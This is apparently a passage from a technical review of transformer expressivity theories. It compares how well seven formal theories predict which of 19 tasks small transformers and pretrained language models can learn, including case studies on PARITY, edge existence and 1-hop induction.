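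Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, proves that interpreting sentences with unfamiliar, deeper nesting is at least as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas, which is outside TC0 unless TC0 = NC1. Wei combines this with Kraus and colleagues' TC0 result to argue that transformers cannot learn to interpret such sentences. This conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. The theorem is about an idealised learner and a fixed alphabet, and it rules out a guarantee for unlimited lengths. It does not show that gradient descent must fail on sentences of realistic depth, and Kraus and colleagues' own construction lifts the limit when the alphabet may grow.

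### Seven theories tested on 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues used 19 tasks to compare seven theories of what transformers can do. For each theory, they classified the tasks it covered as easy or hard by the theory's own criterion.

| Theory | A task is easy if |
|---|---|
| Star-free | it is a regular language that needs no counting modulo a number |
| AC0 | constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates solve it |
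| TC0 | such circuits with threshold gates solve it |
| C-RASP | a C-RASP program solves it |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | many machines with small memories solve it in a fixed number of rounds of messages |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles) | at any split of the input, a fixed-size summary of the first part and a fixed number of symbols from it are enough |
| Sensitivity | its average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input length |

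They then ran three kinds of test. In the first, they trained small four-layer transformers on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of that size. In the second, they trained transformers on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using three model sizes and nine positional encodings. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, without reasoning, at sizes up to 128. A task counted as easy in the first and third tests if the best network or model reached 90 per cent accuracy at the largest size, and in the second if it did so at every size. They corrected accuracy for guessing on most tasks.

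The next table shows how many predictions matched the results. The sensitivity theory covers only Boolean functions, so it yields fewer predictions. The last row gives the score for predicting that every task is hard.

| Theory | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
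| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best among the theories that cover all the tasks. On longer inputs, only C-RASP and the sensitivity theory (on the few tasks it covers) beat the rule of predicting that everything is hard. No theory beat that rule for pretrained models.

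Predictions of "hard" were correct much more often than predictions of "easy". Counting each theory's prediction for each task separately, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions matched the same-size results, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. On longer inputs, the figures are 27 of 34 and 33 of 68. Part of the gap exists because most tasks were hard, so a "hard" prediction was more likely to be right by chance. But the grounds for "easy" predictions are also weaker. Some rely on a hand-made construction that training may not find. TC0 provides only an upper bound, so "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

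### Right and wrong for other reasons

Expressivity results correctly predict that PARITY is hard to learn, but for the wrong reason. The prediction rests on the fact that star-free, AC0 and C-RASP cannot express PARITY at every length, yet Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed on strings of just eight bits. The network read each bit as a separate symbol and answered after the last one. There are 256 such strings, so the largest training set, with 65,536 examples, contained each of them about 256 times. Over the whole run, the network saw each string about 2,000 times, but its accuracy on the training examples was only 49.7 to 59.1 per cent across five random starts.

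The network could have succeeded by memorising 256 answers, and it had 1,024 hidden units in each layer. A limit that applies only as strings get longer cannot explain this failure, so the cause must lie in training. Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity theory comes closest to the right mechanism, but that theory is also mainly about long strings. The training recipe probably mattered too, since some of Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned PARITY in runs that sampled roughly 20 times as many strings.

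Small transformers also failed at edge existence because of training. In this task, the input lists a graph's arrows, and the network must say whether a particular arrow is among them. The transformers did not learn this from the final answer alone. When the researchers put the question before the list and labelled every arrow as a match or not, the transformers learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run came close, with 87 per cent. One network trained on graphs of up to 32 nodes was accurate on graphs of up to 256. The experiment changed both the input order and the labels, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

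C-RASP failed most clearly on 1-hop induction, in which the network has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and return the symbol that followed it. Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program does this, because C-RASP has no way to look for a particular symbol and read the symbol next to it. Small transformers learned the task anyway, and five of the 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding generalised to inputs of 256 symbols.

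This result contradicts C-RASP's practical prediction more than it contradicts the theorem. The test strings used four symbols and never repeated a symbol immediately, so the most recent earlier occurrence was at most eight positions back in about 94 per cent of them. A network that looks back only eight positions would therefore pass the 90 per cent threshold at every length. C-RASP with fixed distances can look back that far, although it cannot solve the task exactly. The successful encodings were also relative, meaning that they depend on the distance between symbols, and Huang and colleagues' theorem does not cover relative encodings.

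Altabaa and colleagues found a case where program size matters instead. A single attention head can solve their retrieval tasks with m-bit keys using vectors of length proportional to m, but any C-RASP program that solves them must have a size of at least about 2^m/m, which is more than 50,000 for m = 20. In their experiments, transformers restricted to C-RASP's uniform averaging did worse on these tasks than ordinary transformers.

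C-RASP's prediction was partly right for brackets of one kind with unlimited nesting, a task that a C-RASP program can solve by counting. One of the 27 combinations generalised to inputs of size 256, in one of its five random starts. Like the program, it used no positional encoding apart from a marker at the beginning. In the same-size test, which used a different positional encoding, networks solved the task only up to size 64.

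### Pretrained models with and without reasoning

The five pretrained models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. Without reasoning, the models succeeded reliably only on edge existence and on checking whether every bit is a 1, both of which require finding a single item in a list. They failed on MAJORITY at larger sizes, although small transformers trained for that task had solved it. Those small transformers had not learned edge existence from final answers. Both groups are transformers, so neither the architecture nor the existence of suitable weights explains the difference. The groups also differ in size, training data and training methods.

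With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including PARITY. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and checking whether three indexed bits are all 1s. The bracket failures probably came from the answer format, which asked for all permitted next symbols after every prefix. Depending on the format, 3 to 25 per cent of the answers ran out of space, but leaving them out would not have changed the grade. None of the seven theories covers this setting, because they all describe a single pass through the network.
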